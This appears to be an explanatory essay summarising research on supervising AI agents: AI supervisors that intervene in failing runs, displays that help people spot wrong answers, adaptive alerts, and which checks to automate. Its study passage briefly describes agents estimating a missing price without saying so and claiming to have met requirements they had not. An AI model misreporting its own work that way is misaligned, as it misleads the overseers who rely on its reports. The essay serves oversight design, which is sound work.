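Blocking an action doesn't complete the job. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether an AI supervisor can put a failing agent back on course. They simulated the back office of an online retailer, where agents handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. Before every refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the job was finished, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know whether the run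 would fail.

To score an intervention, the software restored the simulation to the moment before the action. The same agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action. The supervisor's score was

success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

with five percentage points deducted for interrupting. The second term matters because an agent sometimes recovers without help. Five models supervised 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

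| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Gain in success there, in points | Intervened in sound runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

All five intervened in nearly every failing run, yet they raised the success rate by less than half. Much of the difficulty was choosing a useful action early enough for it to work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as the best. If that holds elsewhere, a check before every irreversible action needn't be expensive.

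GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failed runs afterwards. Given the full record and told the run had failed, it chose corrections that raised success by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. It tended to intervene early by making the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear difference between them. One model's result can't establish anything about people, but it is a reason to test whether supervisors who explain failures very well in debriefs also stop the next one.

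Several features of the study limit what an employer can conclude from it. The failing agents were small models, and one produced 41 of the 62 failures. Seven in ten runs were heading for failure. If only one in 100 were failing, a supervisor that interrupted 8% of sound runs would interrupt about eight sound runs for every failing one. Interruptions did almost no harm in this simulation because the agent usually finished the job anyway, but a needless stop during a payment run could do harm. The study had no human supervisors, so it can't show whether the models would outperform a trained person.

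### What a better display achieves

Adding information to the screen can help, but so far displays have improved people's speed and confidence more than their ability to catch errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched people use the standard display of a web-browsing agent, which lists every step. One task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed.

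The researchers then had 12 people judge finished answers with three shorter displays:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main steps as connected boxes.
- **Citation:** a short written justification, with links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, plus a list of the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, one assumption might be that the family brings no guests.

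| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 9 min 2 s |

The ranking is uncertain because each display came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The reasons people gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a price, and a flowchart shows little except the process.

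For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full list of steps and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the standard one. The published averages imply that the difference came from accepting more of the right answers. People rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

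When they recognised an error, they took about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The checklist may have contributed. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met appeared with a green tick.

The sample is too small to rule out a useful improvement, but the green ticks suggest that designers should take the evidence on the screen from a source other than the agent. If the bookshop adds the size of the nightly backups to its approval prompt, that figure should come from the storage system. Adding the agent's own claim that newer backups exist would make matters worse.

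### Alerts that adapt to attention

Supervisors also can't look at everything on a screen full of evidence. Klößner, Belo and colleagues are developing software that highlights only what a person probably doesn't know (*Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, 2026). Their example is a dashboard that shows eight readings for each of four delivery drones, such as battery level and whether the rotors work.

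The software keeps an estimate of what the person believes each reading to be. A model trained on people's eye movements predicts where she will look next, and the estimate for that reading then becomes correct. Estimates for the others go out of date as the drones move. Through reinforcement learning, the software learns to choose highlights that maximise

−(sum of importance × gap between the real and the believed reading) − 500 × number of highlights

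A rotor failure has an importance of 100, and the distance to the destination has an importance of 1. The penalty of 500 for a highlight is larger than the immediate penalty for any single wrong belief, so a highlight is worthwhile only if the person would otherwise stay wrong for some time.

In one simulated case, a drone met strong wind while a failed rotor was recovering. The software highlighted the rotor, then removed the highlight once the simulated person had looked at the rotor and wind readings, although the wind was still dangerous. A fixed rule would have kept drawing her attention to wind she already knew about. In other cases, the software failed to highlight something it should have.

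Klößner and colleagues have tested this only on simulated people and give no catch rates. An agent's log is also harder to model than a dashboard, because a supervisor can look at a line without understanding it. Some students in the spacecraft experiments opened the right readings and still followed a false diagnosis. A simpler version may be more practical for now, such as a prompt that blocks approval of a permanent deletion until the supervisor has opened the list of files.

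### Choosing a remedy for each decision

The employer should go through the decisions that supervisors now make and ask four questions about each kind.

1. **Can software check it?** If a check is frequent and somebody can define it completely, automate it. Use a fixed rule where possible and an automatic reviewer where the check needs some judgement.
2. **Is the evidence on the screen?** If even the expert in the baseline couldn't find the problem, change the display before training anybody.
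3. **Does the decision depend on knowledge that the software lacks?** If it is also rare and a mistake would be costly, train people for it, using failures that the reviewer allows.
4. **Does the person stop anything that the software lets through?** If she still doesn't after these changes, remove her step and protect against the remaining failures in another way.

Fixed rules can't enforce many of the limits people set for agents. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that people write into a coding agent's standing instructions. An automatic classifier estimated that the agent's built-in permission settings could enforce 16.6% of them, and human checks of a sample suggest that the true share is much lower. A setting can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the file contains. It also can't enforce the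 bookshop's rule that a manual copy may be deleted once a complete newer one exists, because it can't judge completeness. A small script could at least compare file sizes.

That script would also catch the planted failure in the bookshop scenario. Empty backups are good practice material, but a company that relies on a person to notice them has chosen the wrong remedy. Applied to the bookshop, the four questions might give these answers:

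| Decision | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Is the remaining backup empty? | Automate. A script compares the sizes before every deletion |
| Does the request match more files than its description suggests? | Redesign. The prompt shows the full list, taken from the storage system |
| Might an unresolved dispute with a supplier require these old emails? | Train. Only the staff know about the dispute |
| May the agent delete thumbnails that the website recreates? | Remove the approval. A mistake costs a few minutes |

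The fourth question needs a measurement. Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions a month, five of them dangerous, and the reviewer and the supervisor perform as they did in Anthropic's experiment. About once every three years, the supervisor would stop a dangerous action that the reviewer had allowed. At ten seconds a prompt, she would spend about 490 hours reviewing for each one she stopped. If training raised her catch rate on those actions from 5% to 50%, she would stop one about every four months, with about 50 hours of reviewing for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the actions would do. Asking her only about the few irreversible actions would probably save more time than either course.

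To measure how often its supervisors catch failures that the automatic reviewer allows, an employer needs to test them on many such failures. If supervisors stop none of 30, their real catch rate could still be almost 10%, but if they stop none of 100, it is probably below 3%. An employer covered by the EU's rules for high-risk systems will have to keep some human oversight, but it can still choose which decisions supervisors spend their time on.

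Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes roughly this division of work at Nuro, an autonomous-driving company. Engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and the automatic reviewer judges the remaining actions. One engineer lets three or four sessions run by themselves but reads each comment the agent writes on another team's code before it goes out. The account gives no error rates, so it doesn't show that this arrangement is safer.

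An employer that automates the easy checks will need fewer hours of supervision but more rehearsal for each hour of supervision, as Bainbridge would have predicted. It will also have to ask the fourth question again whenever the automatic reviewer changes, because an update can stop failures that supervisors spent months learning to catch and let through others they have never seen.
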